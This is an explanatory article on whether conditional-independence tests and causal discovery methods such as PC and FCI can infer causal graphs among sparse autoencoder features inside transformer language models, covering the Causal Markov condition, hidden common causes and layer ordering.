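# Inferring causal structure among a language model's internal features from conditional-independence tests

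## What is a causal graph of a model's internal features, and why infer one from data?

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second even if the other variables in the diagram were held fixed. Causal discovery is the attempt to infer such a graph from data. It is useful to epidemiologists, economists and geneticists, who can measure many variables but experiment on few of them. Constraint-based causal discovery infers the graph from which variables are statistically independent of which others, given the values of some of the rest.

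A few researchers have recently applied tools of this kind to language models. The variables are then numbers inside the model as it processes text, and an arrow would mean that one internal quantity directly influences another. This is an odd use for the tools, because anyone with a model's code and weights can rerun it on the same input as often as they like. But nobody can simply read from the code and weights which internal quantities affect which others when the model handles ordinary text.

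### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) names the decoder-only transformer as the standard design behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A transformer might have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per word position, like the Gaperon model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studies verb agreement with test items such as "The secretaries near the cars". Given those words, a competent model gives more probability to "have" than to "has" as the next word.

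The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer adds to the stream twice. First, its attention heads, working in parallel, bring in information from the current and earlier positions. Each head computes a weight for every such position, takes a weighted sum of the streams there, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result to the current stream. This is how the information that "secretaries" is plural can reach the position of "cars". Then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. In simplified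 form, the two steps are x′ = x + Attention(streams up to this position) and x″ = x′ + MLP(x′). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full description. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position, the only one with access to the whole prompt, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

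An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the model computes. A feature is a scalar variable computed from an activation, usually in the hope that it tracks one concept. A single coordinate of an activation rarely tracks a recognisable concept, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, plus an error term.

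In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. Each SAE multiplies an activation vector x by an encoder matrix with one row per dictionary entry, adds a bias, and sets to zero any result below a threshold learned separately for each entry. The entries with nonzero results are the active features. A decoder then multiplies each of these results by a fixed direction for that feature and sums the products to approximate x. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features. The dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million entries, with targets of 10 to 150 active at a time. The reconstruction is never perfect. In the small model that Marks and colleagues studied, the error term accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations.

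### How a fixed network yields random variables

A language model's forward pass is deterministic, so running the same prompt twice produces the same activations. Chatbots vary their answers because they draw the next token at random from the output probabilities after the forward pass. It may therefore not be obvious what variation inside the model statistical methods could analyze.

The randomness in a feature's value comes from the prompts. If we run the model on ten thousand passages drawn from a corpus and record the feature's value at some position in each, we get ten thousand numbers, mostly zeros, with a distribution like any other measurement. The prompt distribution is the population of texts from which the passages are drawn. For example, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses random text from the web corpus FineWeb, Google's Gemma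 2 27B, and a dictionary of about 131,000 features in layer 10, of which about 134 were active on an average token.

A causal graph inferred from data describes a model on a particular corpus, and a different corpus may well give a different graph. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* compares graphs from FineWeb with graphs from WMDP-bio, a dataset about hazardous biology, and reports some structure common to both and some specific to each.

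Two features X and Y are dependent when the value of one helps predict the other. They are conditionally independent given Z when Y gives no further information about X once Z is known, so that P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z). For example, taller schoolchildren know more words, but among children of the same age, height doesn't help predict vocabulary. Joining every pair of features that stay dependent given all the others produces a dependence graph, whose edges have no direction and don't imply causation. The LessWrong post and the FineWeb–WMDP-bio comparison both estimate approximations to such a graph.

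### Arrows, equations and interventions

Causal claims have a direction, so the usual way to represent them is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a graph of arrows with no loops. A minimal example, for a set of weather stations, is "altitude → temperature". A structural causal model adds equations to the arrows. Each variable gets an assignment X := f(parents of X, U), where the parents are the variables with arrows into X, and U is a noise term for everything the model leaves out. For the weather stations, temperature := f(altitude, U), where U includes latitude, wind and other factors. The := sign shows that the assignment runs one way, so heating a station does not change its altitude.

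An intervention sets a variable from outside while leaving the rest of the computation unchanged. In a structural causal model, it replaces the variable's assignment with a constant, written do(X := x). *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a trait. Knocking out gene A reduces the trait because A causes it, but knocking out gene B has no effect because B only shares a cause with the trait.

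The same operation works inside a language model, where interpretability researchers call it activation patching. Marks and colleagues describe running a model on "The teacher", replacing one activation with the value it has when the input is "The teachers", and measuring how much the log-probability of "are" changes relative to that of "is".

We can imagine three features at the end of the secretaries prompt. One in layer 5 is on when the subject is plural, one in layer 10 is on when a phrase describing a plural subject has just ended, and one in layer 15 is on when a plural verb should come next. Such relations between layers are plausible. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues found many features that pass through from the previous layer, and some that behave roughly like and/or combinations of earlier ones.

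Over a corpus, all three features tend to go on and off together. They could form a chain, 5 → 10 → 15, in which the layer-10 feature passes the plural information from layer 5 to layer 15. Or the layer-5 feature could be a common cause of the other two, with no arrow between 10 and 15. Suppose the layer-5 feature is on in half the prompts, and the features joined by each arrow match in 90% of prompts, with other things in the text causing the mismatches. Then every pair of features agrees in at least 82% of prompts under either structure, and the raw correlations look similar.

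The common-cause and chain graphs can be told apart using the prompts where the layer-5 feature is on. Under the common cause, the layer-15 feature is on in 90% of these prompts whether or not the layer-10 feature is on, so the layer-10 and layer-15 features are independent given the layer-5 feature. Under the chain, the layer-15 feature is on in 90% of the prompts where the layer-10 feature is also on, but in only 10% of those where it is off. An intervention distinguishes the two graphs more directly, because setting the layer-10 feature to zero changes the layer-15 feature only under the chain. Inferring the graph from the independences requires extra assumptions, chiefly the Causal Markov condition with its graphical rule, d-separation. It also requires assuming that no unlisted fourth feature influences two of the three.

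Constraint-based methods run many tests like this one and keep the graphs that fit the results, of which there are often several. Score-based methods score each candidate graph by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for extra arrows, and look for the highest score. The search is the hard part, since ten variables already allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ DAGs. Continuous-optimisation methods avoid this search by gradually adjusting a matrix of connection strengths, with a penalty that reaches zero only when the matrix contains no loops. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, applied one such method, DAGMA, to 64 SAE features from layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium. The arrows in the resulting graph cannot represent one feature acting on another within the forward pass, because all the features come from one layer and the SAE computes them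 in parallel from the same activation.

The word "faithfulness" also has two meanings in this literature. Causal faithfulness is the assumption that the data show no independences beyond those the graph implies. Constraint-based methods need it because they remove a connection whenever they find an independence. If two routes from one feature to another cancelled, these methods would remove a connection that is really there. Explanatory faithfulness is a score for how well a proposed explanation matches what the model does. Marks and colleagues compute it for a circuit, a subset of features that should account for some behaviour. They fix everything outside the circuit at its average value and measure how much of the model's performance remains, on a scale where 0 is the model with everything fixed at its average and 1 is the intact model. A circuit can score close to 1 even when the data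 violate causal faithfulness. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses "mechanistic faithfulness" for a related measure of whether a simplified stand-in for the model reacts to perturbations as the model does.

### Why not read the wiring, or just intervene?

A language model's code determines one causal graph by fixing which component's output feeds which other component. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat this computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output, but point out that it is too large to interpret directly. Researchers therefore usually want a smaller graph over parts they have chosen, such as a graph of features. An arrow in a feature graph represents influence that is direct relative to the chosen features. For example, if a layer-5 feature influences a layer-15 feature through a layer-10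 feature, omitting the layer-10 feature from the graph produces a direct arrow from layer 5 to layer 15. Even a correct feature graph doesn't fully describe a mechanism, because an arrow from the layer-5 feature to the layer-10 feature doesn't show which heads and MLPs carry the influence or what function they compute.

The wiring forbids influence from later layers to earlier ones, and from later positions to earlier ones. It permits almost everything else, because all layers add to the same stream. The weights don't show which of the permitted connections matter. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) calculated the strength of every direct connection, about 331 million in all, between the tokens, positions, features and outputs of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to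 a next token favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output worsened the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. But to find those connections, they had to measure effects over about 537 million tokens of text. Deleting the numerically smallest weights instead did far worse.

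That result is a good argument for using data at some stage. Natural prompts show which combinations of features are ever active together, which the weights alone don't show. Interventions can miss this too, because they can force a feature to a value that no real text would produce, and the response then comes from a state the model never enters in use.

Cost is the more common argument, and I think a weaker one on inspection.

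Two layers with 16,000-entry dictionaries have 256 million pairs of features between them, and one recording of activations over a corpus can be used to test every pair. Interventions on the same two layers take 16,000 patches per prompt, because patching a feature in the earlier layer shows the change in every later feature in the same run. Most of the computation goes into separating direct influence from influence that travels through other features, which requires holding those other features fixed as well. Marks and colleagues use gradient approximations because exact interventions on so many components take too long.

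One objection to inferring the graph from recorded data is that a researcher can intervene on any part of the model. Biologists rely on observation because knocking out genes is slow and some experiments are impossible, but someone with a model's weights can set any activation to any value on the same prompt and leave the rest of the computation untouched. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence into three levels: associations in recorded data, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened on one particular input. Evidence from one level does not support claims at the next. For example, if the activations in some layer predict that a model will refuse a request, that layer may be causing the refusal, or an earlier layer may be causing both the activations and the refusal. Telling these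 apart requires an intervention or further assumptions. Ameisen and colleagues already use a model's weights and activations to build feature graphs for single prompts, with up to millions of edges, and then check the graphs by perturbing features.

So inferring the graph from observation requires a justification here that it doesn't require in genetics. The most modest one is that it could filter hundreds of millions of possible arrows down to a list short enough to patch one by one. Even a filter is useful only if independence between activations is related to influence inside the network.

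## Does the Causal Markov condition hold inside a transformer?

The principle that connects influence to independence is the Causal Markov condition. It requires each variable in a causal graph to be independent of everything that is not its effect, once we know its direct causes. To state it exactly, let PA(X) be the parents of X, and let the descendants of X be all the variables that we can reach from X by following arrows forwards. A probability distribution P satisfies the condition relative to a DAG if, for every variable X and every set Y of other variables that contains no descendant of X,

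P(X | PA(X), Y) = P(X | PA(X)).

Whether the causal Markov condition holds inside a transformer depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph includes everything the model computes, the condition holds but has almost no content. If it includes only some features, the condition usually fails.

Judea Pearl's textbook chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* illustrates the condition with a pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs, rain and sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Wetness is the only parent of slipperiness. So once we know that the pavement is wet, the season, the rain and the sprinkler give no further information about whether it is slippery. The condition also lets us write the joint distribution as a product with one factor per variable:

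P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet).

### Reading independences off the arrows

The definition above is the local form of the condition, because it concerns the independence of each variable from its non-descendants given its parents. It implies many other independences, and d-separation (the d stands for "directional") is the rule for finding them. The rule works path by path, based on how the arrows meet at each variable along the path. A path is any sequence of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point.

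In both the chain 5 → 10 → 15 and the fork 10 ← 5 → 15 from the secretaries example, the two outer features are dependent, but they become independent once we condition on the middle one.

Conditioning on a collider, a variable that two arrows point into, can make its causes dependent even if they are otherwise independent. Suppose one feature is active on French text, another on text that contains code, and a later feature whenever at least one of these is active. The French and code features are each active in 10% of prompts, independently. Across all prompts, knowing that a text is French doesn't help predict whether it contains code. But among the prompts where the later feature is active, only 10% of the French texts contain code, while all of the others do. Conditioning on a variable further downstream can have the same effect, since it carries information about the collider.

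A set of variables Z therefore blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. The global form of the Causal Markov condition requires X and Y to be independent given Z whenever Z d-separates them. For a DAG, the local form, the global form and the product formula are equivalent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* explains. The global form is more convenient for testing because it applies to any two features and any set Z.

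Colliders also make a dependence graph differ from a causal graph with its arrowheads removed. A dependence graph conditions on other features, including common effects, so it would join the French feature to the code feature even though neither influences the other.

The causal Markov condition uses missing connections in a causal graph to infer independences, but it never implies that two variables are dependent. If Z does not d-separate X from Y, then X and Y are dependent given Z in almost all distributions that fit the graph. Causal faithfulness rules out any exceptions.

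### Why independent noise is enough

Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that the distribution produced by a structural causal model satisfies the Causal Markov condition relative to the model's graph if the graph has no loops and the noise terms are jointly independent. The functions in the assignments and the distributions of the noise terms can have any form.

Frank Arntzenius (2005), in *Notes to Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, sketches a proof that substitutes the assignments into one another until each variable is a function of noise terms alone. X's noise term can affect only X and its descendants. The parents of X and its other non-descendants are therefore functions of the remaining noise terms, which are independent of X's own. Once we know the parents, X varies only through its own noise term, and the non-descendants contain no information about that noise term.

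There is some disagreement about what the theorem achieves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pearl thinks the condition marks the point at which a model includes enough variables for the remaining influences to be independent. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who developed much of constraint-based discovery, treat it as an empirical claim about well-chosen variables. They add that randomised trials already assume it. If a researcher assigns a drug at random and recovery still correlates with the drug, concluding that the drug caused the recovery assumes that there are no unexplained correlations.

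Independent noise is a substantial assumption in weather or medicine, but we can check it in a language model because we know the assignments and where the randomness enters.

### A forward pass with nothing left out

We can treat the whole prompt as one variable, whose possible values are entire texts, and make it the only root of the graph, meaning the only variable without parents. Every other variable is an activation that the model computes exactly from its parents. There are no noise terms that could be dependent, so the theorem applies. The condition also follows directly, because once we know an activation's parents we know its value, and a quantity with only one possible value is independent of everything.

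The causal Markov condition holds for any prompt distribution and any weights, which shows how weak it is. It even holds relative to badly wrong graphs. For example, a graph could have an arrow from the prompt to every activation and no other arrows. Each activation is constant given the prompt, so the distribution satisfies the condition relative to this graph, even though the graph leaves out every layer's influence on the next.

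The correct graph implies very few useful independences either. Suppose Z is a set of activations that leaves the values of both X and Y open. Then there must be a route of arrows from the prompt to X that avoids Z, and another from the prompt to Y. If we follow the two routes from the last variable they share, they form a path between X and Y that has no collider and does not pass through Z, so Z doesn't d-separate them. In a noise-free network with one root, then, Z can d-separate two variables only if it already determines at least one of them. (Such a network can also produce independences that the graph doesn't imply, which is a separate difficulty for the tests.)

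The causal Markov condition fails if we make each token its own root, even though the model looks up a separate vector for each one. Roots have no parents and are not descendants of one another, so the condition requires the tokens to be independent, but in English text "United" makes "States" far more likely to come next. To explain this dependence, the graph needs a common cause of the tokens, such as the topic, the writer or the language, all of which lie outside the network. Arrows from earlier tokens to later ones would also account for the correlations, and they may fairly describe how a person wrote the text. But they would misdescribe the forward pass, because replacing the first token of a prompt does not change the second.

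### What goes wrong when the graph leaves variables out

Researchers run causal discovery on selected features rather than on every activation in a model, so the causal Markov condition has to hold over those features alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) discusses an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who proposed a precursor of the condition in the 1950s. The two leading actors of a travelling theatre troupe often fall ill on the same night because they eat together and sometimes share tainted food. A common cause can correlate features in the same way. Suppose 10% of the prompts in a corpus are about cooking, and an early activation tracks this topic. Two features in a later layer, one for ingredients and one for instructions, both use that activation. Each is active in 80% of the cooking prompts and 10% of the rest,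 and the two are independent given the topic. Each feature is then active in 17% of all prompts, and both are active together in 7.3%, compared with 2.9% if they were independent overall.

Neither feature influences the other, so the true causal graph over the pair has two variables and no arrow. Under the Causal Markov condition, that graph implies that the features are independent, but they are strongly dependent in the data, so the distribution violates the condition relative to the true graph. A method that assumes the condition will infer that one feature influences the other, and collecting more prompts will only strengthen the statistical evidence for that false conclusion.

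The missing requirement is causal sufficiency, which means that the set of variables leaves out no variable that would be a direct cause of two of its members. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen express the same requirement as joint independence of the noise terms, because an unmeasured influence on two variables makes their noise terms dependent.

Causal sufficiency is very hard to achieve inside a transformer. The prompt is a cause of every feature, and it will almost always affect any two of them by routes that avoid the other features on the researcher's list. A list that omits the prompt is causally insufficient, but adding the prompt leaves nothing to test, because every feature is constant given the prompt. Including a full dictionary of SAE features from an earlier layer captures more of the prompt's influence, but not all of it, since the SAE's error term also feeds later layers.

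Independence is more plausible in the ordinary world than inside a transformer. Arntzenius's older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, explains why the condition so often works for cases like the two actors. Whether an actor falls ill depends on the food and on many small facts about that actor's body. Those facts developed chaotically in two separate places, so they are independent. Arntzenius contrasts this with a flock of birds, whose members constrain one another so closely that we usually treat the flock as a single system. Features at one token position look more like the flock, because they are all functions of one vector and no physical separation keeps the remaining influences on them independent.

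The choice of variables can also create dependence by itself. Arntzenius considers two independent quantities A and B, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and defines D = A + B and E = A − B. Whenever D is not zero, E must be zero, so D and E are strongly dependent. We can also define A and B from D and E, so the algebra gives no reason to prefer A and B. Similarly, two SAE features that weight some of the same coordinates of an activation can be dependent even if the coordinates are independent.

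### Two-headed arrows

In causal discovery, a two-headed arrow, X ↔ Y, is the standard way to show that a variable omitted from the graph influences both X and Y. The d-separation rule still applies, and each end of a two-headed arrow counts as an arrowhead when we look for colliders. If adding the omitted causes would give a DAG that satisfies the causal Markov condition, the distribution over the variables in the graph satisfies the global form of the condition relative to the graph with two-headed arrows. The local form can fail because some parents are missing.

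For example, suppose the plural features form the chain 5 → 10 → 15, and the topic of the text also affects the layer-5 and layer-15 features directly. The correct graph over the three features is the chain plus 5 ↔ 15. The chain alone implies that the layer-5 and layer-15 features are independent given the layer-10 feature, but in the data they will normally be dependent, because the path through the topic stays open. A researcher who assumes causal sufficiency would add an arrow from 5 to 15 and report a direct influence, even though all of the layer-5 feature's influence passes through the layer-10 feature.

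The prompt is a hidden common cause of almost any two features, so the strictly correct graph over a selection of features has a two-headed arrow between nearly every pair and implies almost no independences. Methods that allow for hidden causes can produce a sparser graph only if many of the hidden influences are too weak for the tests to detect.

### The complete-graph problem

Even without hidden causes, the condition has content only where arrows are missing. With two variables and an arrow X → Y, it imposes nothing. X and Y may be dependent or independent, and the distribution satisfies the condition either way. The same is true of any complete DAG, in which every pair of variables has an arrow between them. Put the variables in an order that agrees with the arrows. The parents of each variable are then all the variables before it, and those are also its only non-descendants. So the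 condition requires each variable to be independent of its parents given its parents, which is always true. The product formula becomes

P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × P(X₃ | X₁, X₂) × …,

and every probability distribution has this form.

The residual stream gives a transformer a graph of this kind. Every attention block and MLP reads from and adds to the same stream, so every earlier block is a direct input to every later one. A model with 32 layers has 64 such blocks. If we treat each block as one variable covering all positions and count the embeddings as one more, there are 2,080 pairs of variables, and an arrow joins every pair. No activation data could violate the Causal Markov condition relative to this graph.

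A more detailed graph does have missing edges. Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel and don't feed one another, and nothing flows from later positions to earlier ones. If we treat the whole residual stream after each layer as one variable, the graph becomes a chain, and the stream after layer 20 is independent of the stream after layer 10 given the stream after layer 19. These independences are real but uninformative, because the variables we condition on already determine one of the variables being tested.

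Researchers are interested in a different sort of gap, where the architecture permits a connection but the trained weights barely use it. Turner, Wu and Batson found many such connections in their one-layer model, which makes a sparse feature graph a reasonable goal. But barely used connections still count as arrows. A graph that omits them satisfies the condition at best approximately, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the approximation is close enough for a test on a large sample to find independence.

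Sparse feature graphs are at least falsifiable, because a graph with few arrows implies many independences that the data can contradict.

### Cartwright's factory

The failures so far have come from leaving something out, but the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that the condition can fail even when the graph omits no cause. Her example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is a factory that makes a chemical for treating sewage. The process is genuinely random, and each time the factory starts it, the chemical appears with probability 0.8. Whenever the chemical appears, so does a pollutant. Neither causes the other, and starting the process is their only common cause.

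If that common cause screened off its effects, they would be independent given the cause, and the probability of getting both would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In Cartwright's factory it is 0.8, so even if we know everything about the start of the process, we can still learn from the pollutant whether the chemical is there.

Glymour replies that nobody has ever found such a factory. This is a good reply if the condition is an empirical generalisation, but a weaker one if it is part of what causation means, because Cartwright's story seems coherent. Defenders can also deny that the chance is real. Perhaps a small difference in temperature or purity decides whether each run succeeds. That difference would be a common cause of the chemical and the pollutant, and including it would remove the dependence. Pearl relies on a general version of this reply, since he regards macroscopic systems as deterministic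 and thinks probabilities reflect causes we haven't measured.

The reply is less convincing in physics. Arntzenius describes a particle that decays into two parts whose total momentum is fixed. If nothing beforehand determines how the momentum divides, the momentum of one part still carries information about the other, whatever we know about the original particle.

Hausman and Woodward defend the condition on other grounds in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999). They argue that it is implicit in the idea that causes are means of manipulating their effects, so rejecting the condition would mean rejecting that idea. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they add that violations would conflict with the expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. This explains the condition's appeal, but someone who accepts Cartwright's factory counterexample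 might reject that expectation.

We don't need to settle this dispute for a forward pass, because the pass is deterministic and so the reply from determinism holds. Data from a forward pass can still look like data from the factory. Suppose a researcher records whether a prompt contains a question, and two later features are both active in the same 80% of the prompts that do. The recorded variable does not screen off the two features from each other, and the probabilities match those in Cartwright's example. But the rest of the prompt provides a fuller cause, so this is an ordinary case of a hidden common cause, or of a recorded cause that is too coarse.

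Token sampling introduces chance for an observer who cannot see the random numbers. Suppose a model is given "She sat down by the" and assigns "river" a probability of 0.8. The program draws a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the new pass, two features may each be active exactly when the new token is "river". Given all the activations of the first pass, both are active with probability 0.8, but independence would require 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

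Sampling a token comes closer to Cartwright's factory than anything within a single pass does, but the draw affects later computation only through the token it selects. That token is an intermediate common cause, which Cartwright stipulates her factory does not have, and anyone can record it. Once the graph includes the token and the earlier text, conditioning on them makes both features constant.

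The theorem also applies directly to sampling. Each new token is a function of the model's output probabilities and a random number, and the noise terms are independent if the program draws each number independently. In text the model generates, unlike text it only reads, arrows from earlier tokens to later ones are causal, because replacing an early token changes the probabilities for everything the model writes afterwards. Each token can affect every later one in the context window, so the graph over those tokens is again complete.

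The exception is a shared random seed, the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers. If a researcher samples two continuations with the same seed, and uses a new seed for each pair, the continuations can be dependent even though neither influences the other. The seed is then a hidden common cause, and the graph has to include it.

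## How do independence tests become a graph, and what does knowing the layer order add?

Given a causal graph, the Causal Markov condition implies a set of independences. Causal discovery has to infer the graph from the independences, and the condition alone isn't enough for that, because a complete graph is compatible with any data.

A distribution is causally faithful to a DAG if its only conditional independences are the ones that d-separation implies. When the causal Markov assumption also holds, X and Y are independent given Z exactly when Z d-separates them. If the variables are also causally sufficient, two variables have an arrow between them if and only if they stay dependent whichever set of the other variables we condition on. Conditioning can't block a direct arrow, so under causal faithfulness the two variables it connects are always dependent. If there is no arrow, at least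 one of the two variables is not a cause of the other, and conditioning on that variable's parents blocks every path between them, which makes them independent.

Causal faithfulness is a strong assumption. It fails when two routes of influence cancel out, and it can fail when some variables exactly determine others. This makes it hard to justify for a forward pass, where earlier activations determine later ones. We first consider what the tests could tell us if it held.

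### The PC algorithm

The best-known method built on this rule is PC, which takes its name from the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It has four steps:

1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Test every pair for independence, first without conditioning, then given one other variable, then given two, and so on. Delete an edge as soon as a test finds independence, and record the conditioning set that did it. The conditioning variables need only come from the current neighbours of one member of the pair. Stop when no variable has enough neighbours left to fill a larger set.
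3. Look for triples X – Y – Z in which X and Z have no edge between them. If Y was not in the set that separated X from Z, make Y a collider: X → Y ← Z.
4. Direct any remaining edge for which one of the two directions would create a new collider or a loop.

The features for French text (A) and code (B) from the earlier collider example can illustrate the steps. Both are in layer 4 and feed a feature C in layer 8, which feeds a feature D in layer 12. Suppose that A and B are each active in half of the prompts, independently of each other. C is active in 90% of the prompts where at least one of A and B is active and in 10% of the rest, and D matches C in 90% of prompts. The remaining variation in C and D comes from other details of the text, which are different for C and for D.

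PC starts with six edges. B is active in half of the prompts whether or not A is, so PC deletes A – B in the first round. Every other pair is dependent. For example, D is active in 82% of the prompts where A is active and in 50% of those where A isn't.

In the second round, PC conditions on C. Whether or not A is active, D is active on 90% of the prompts where C is active and 10% of the prompts where C is inactive. PC therefore deletes A – D, and it deletes B – D for the same reason. The edges A – C, B – C and C – D survive all the remaining tests. C – D survives even when PC conditions on both A and B, because C still varies from prompt to prompt and D still depends on it.

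PC then directs the three edges. A and B have no edge between them, and they were independent without conditioning on C, so C must be a collider (A → C ← B). If C were the middle of a chain or a fork, A and B would have been dependent in the first round. The remaining edge must run from C to D, because an arrow from D to C would make C a collider between A and D as well, and then conditioning on C could not have made A and D independent.

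PC has recovered every arrow without any information about layers. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, use the same four-variable structure to contrast PC with a dependence graph, which would wrongly join A to B.

### When several graphs fit equally well

Without B, the example is the chain A → C → D, and its only independence is that of A and D given C. The reversed chain A ← C ← D and the fork A ← C → D imply the same independence and no others, so PC will find the two edges but can't orient either one, even with more prompts. But the three graphs imply different effects of interventions, since setting A to zero changes D only in the first.

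A Markov equivalence class is a set of DAGs that imply the same independences. Two DAGs belong to the same class if and only if they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders among triples whose outer variables have no edge between them. PC outputs a single graph that represents the whole class, with an arrow where an edge has the same direction in every member and a plain edge where its direction varies. The class can be large. If all three features had edges to one another, six DAGs would fit equally well, and with ten fully connected features, about 3.6 million would.

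### Allowing for hidden common causes

PC assumes causal sufficiency, which a selection of features inside a transformer almost never satisfies. FCI (Fast Causal Inference) drops this assumption. It deletes edges much as PC does, with some extra tests, but it puts a separate mark on each end of a surviving edge rather than assuming the edge is an arrow in one direction or the other. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) defines these marks. On an edge between X and Y, an arrowhead at Y means Y is not a cause of X, even indirectly. A tail at X means X is a cause of Y, perhaps indirectly. A circle means the tests don't determine whether the mark is an arrowhead or a tail.

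| Edge | Meaning, if the assumptions hold |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X is a cause of Y |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, so they have a hidden common cause |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X; X may cause Y, or they may share a hidden cause, or both |
| X o–o Y | The tests settle neither end |

Glymour and colleagues give an example of how FCI can detect an unmeasured common cause. It carries over to the ingredients and instructions features, whose common cause, the cooking topic, is not among the variables. Suppose the variables do include an early feature for numerals, which feeds only the ingredients feature, and an early feature for commands, which feeds only the instructions feature, and that these two vary independently of the topic and of each other. The tests then leave three edges in a line: numerals – ingredients – instructions – commands.

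Numerals and instructions are independent without conditioning on ingredients, so ingredients must be a collider, with arrowheads pointing at it from both sides. Instructions must also be a collider, by the same argument. The middle edge therefore gets an arrowhead at each end, which reveals the hidden cause. Given the same test results, PC would produce conflicting directions for the middle edge.

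For the French and code example, FCI returns A o→ C, B o→ C and C → D. It can't exclude a hidden common cause of A and C, but it can exclude one of C and D, because conditioning on C would open a path from A to D through such a cause.

FCI's original rules find every arrowhead that the independences determine but miss some of the tails. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012) adds the rules needed to find the remaining tails.

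### What the architecture settles in advance

Influence in a forward pass never runs back to an earlier layer or token position, so we know the direction of every possible arrow before running any test. Features that an SAE computes from the same vector cannot have arrows between them. When the model generates text, a late-layer feature can also influence early layers at the next position by affecting which token comes next, but this influence still runs forward in time.

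For the plain chain, the layer order is enough to choose between the three DAGs, because only A → C → D has no arrow from a later layer to an earlier one.

Epidemiologists have a similar advantage when they follow people over many years, because a measurement at age 40 can't affect one at age 10. *Do we become wiser with time?* (Bang and Didelez, 2023) studies this "tiered" knowledge, in which later groups of variables can't cause earlier ones. In the paper's example, the independences alone fix the direction of only two of the seven edges. Adding three tiers fixes six, and the remaining edge joins two variables in the same tier. A correct feature graph has no arrows within a layer, so layer order would settle all of its directions.

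But Bang and Didelez also point out that an ordering can rule out an influence but cannot show that one exists. Similarly, *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) notes that tiers do not affect which pairs of variables have an edge in the graph.

This limitation matters most when there are hidden common causes. In FCI's terms, layer order supplies arrowheads but never tails. For the edge A o→ C, layer order already rules out C influencing A. We still don't know whether A influences C or the two only respond to the same thing in the prompt, which is usually what an interpretability researcher wants to find out.

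Layer order does offer a way to check causal sufficiency, though. Two features in the same layer can't cause each other, so if they stay dependent given all the recorded earlier features, the list must omit a common cause. A researcher could count such pairs to see how badly a set of features violates the assumption.

### Finding the parents when the order is known

Layer order simplifies the search for edges if we again assume causal sufficiency. Wocjan, Janzing and Beth (2002), in *Required sample size for learning sparse Bayesian networks with many variables*, set out the main idea, which comes from Pearl. Take the variables in order. For each variable X, find a smallest set S of earlier variables that makes X independent of all the other earlier ones:

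P(X | S) = P(X | all earlier variables).

S is the set of X's parents if the order is a causal order, the variables are causally sufficient, causal faithfulness holds and no variables are exactly dependent. The earlier variables include no descendants of X, so by the Causal Markov condition X's parents screen it off from the other earlier variables. A set that omits a parent doesn't screen X off from that parent, because the arrow between them stays open and causal faithfulness then implies that they are dependent given the set.

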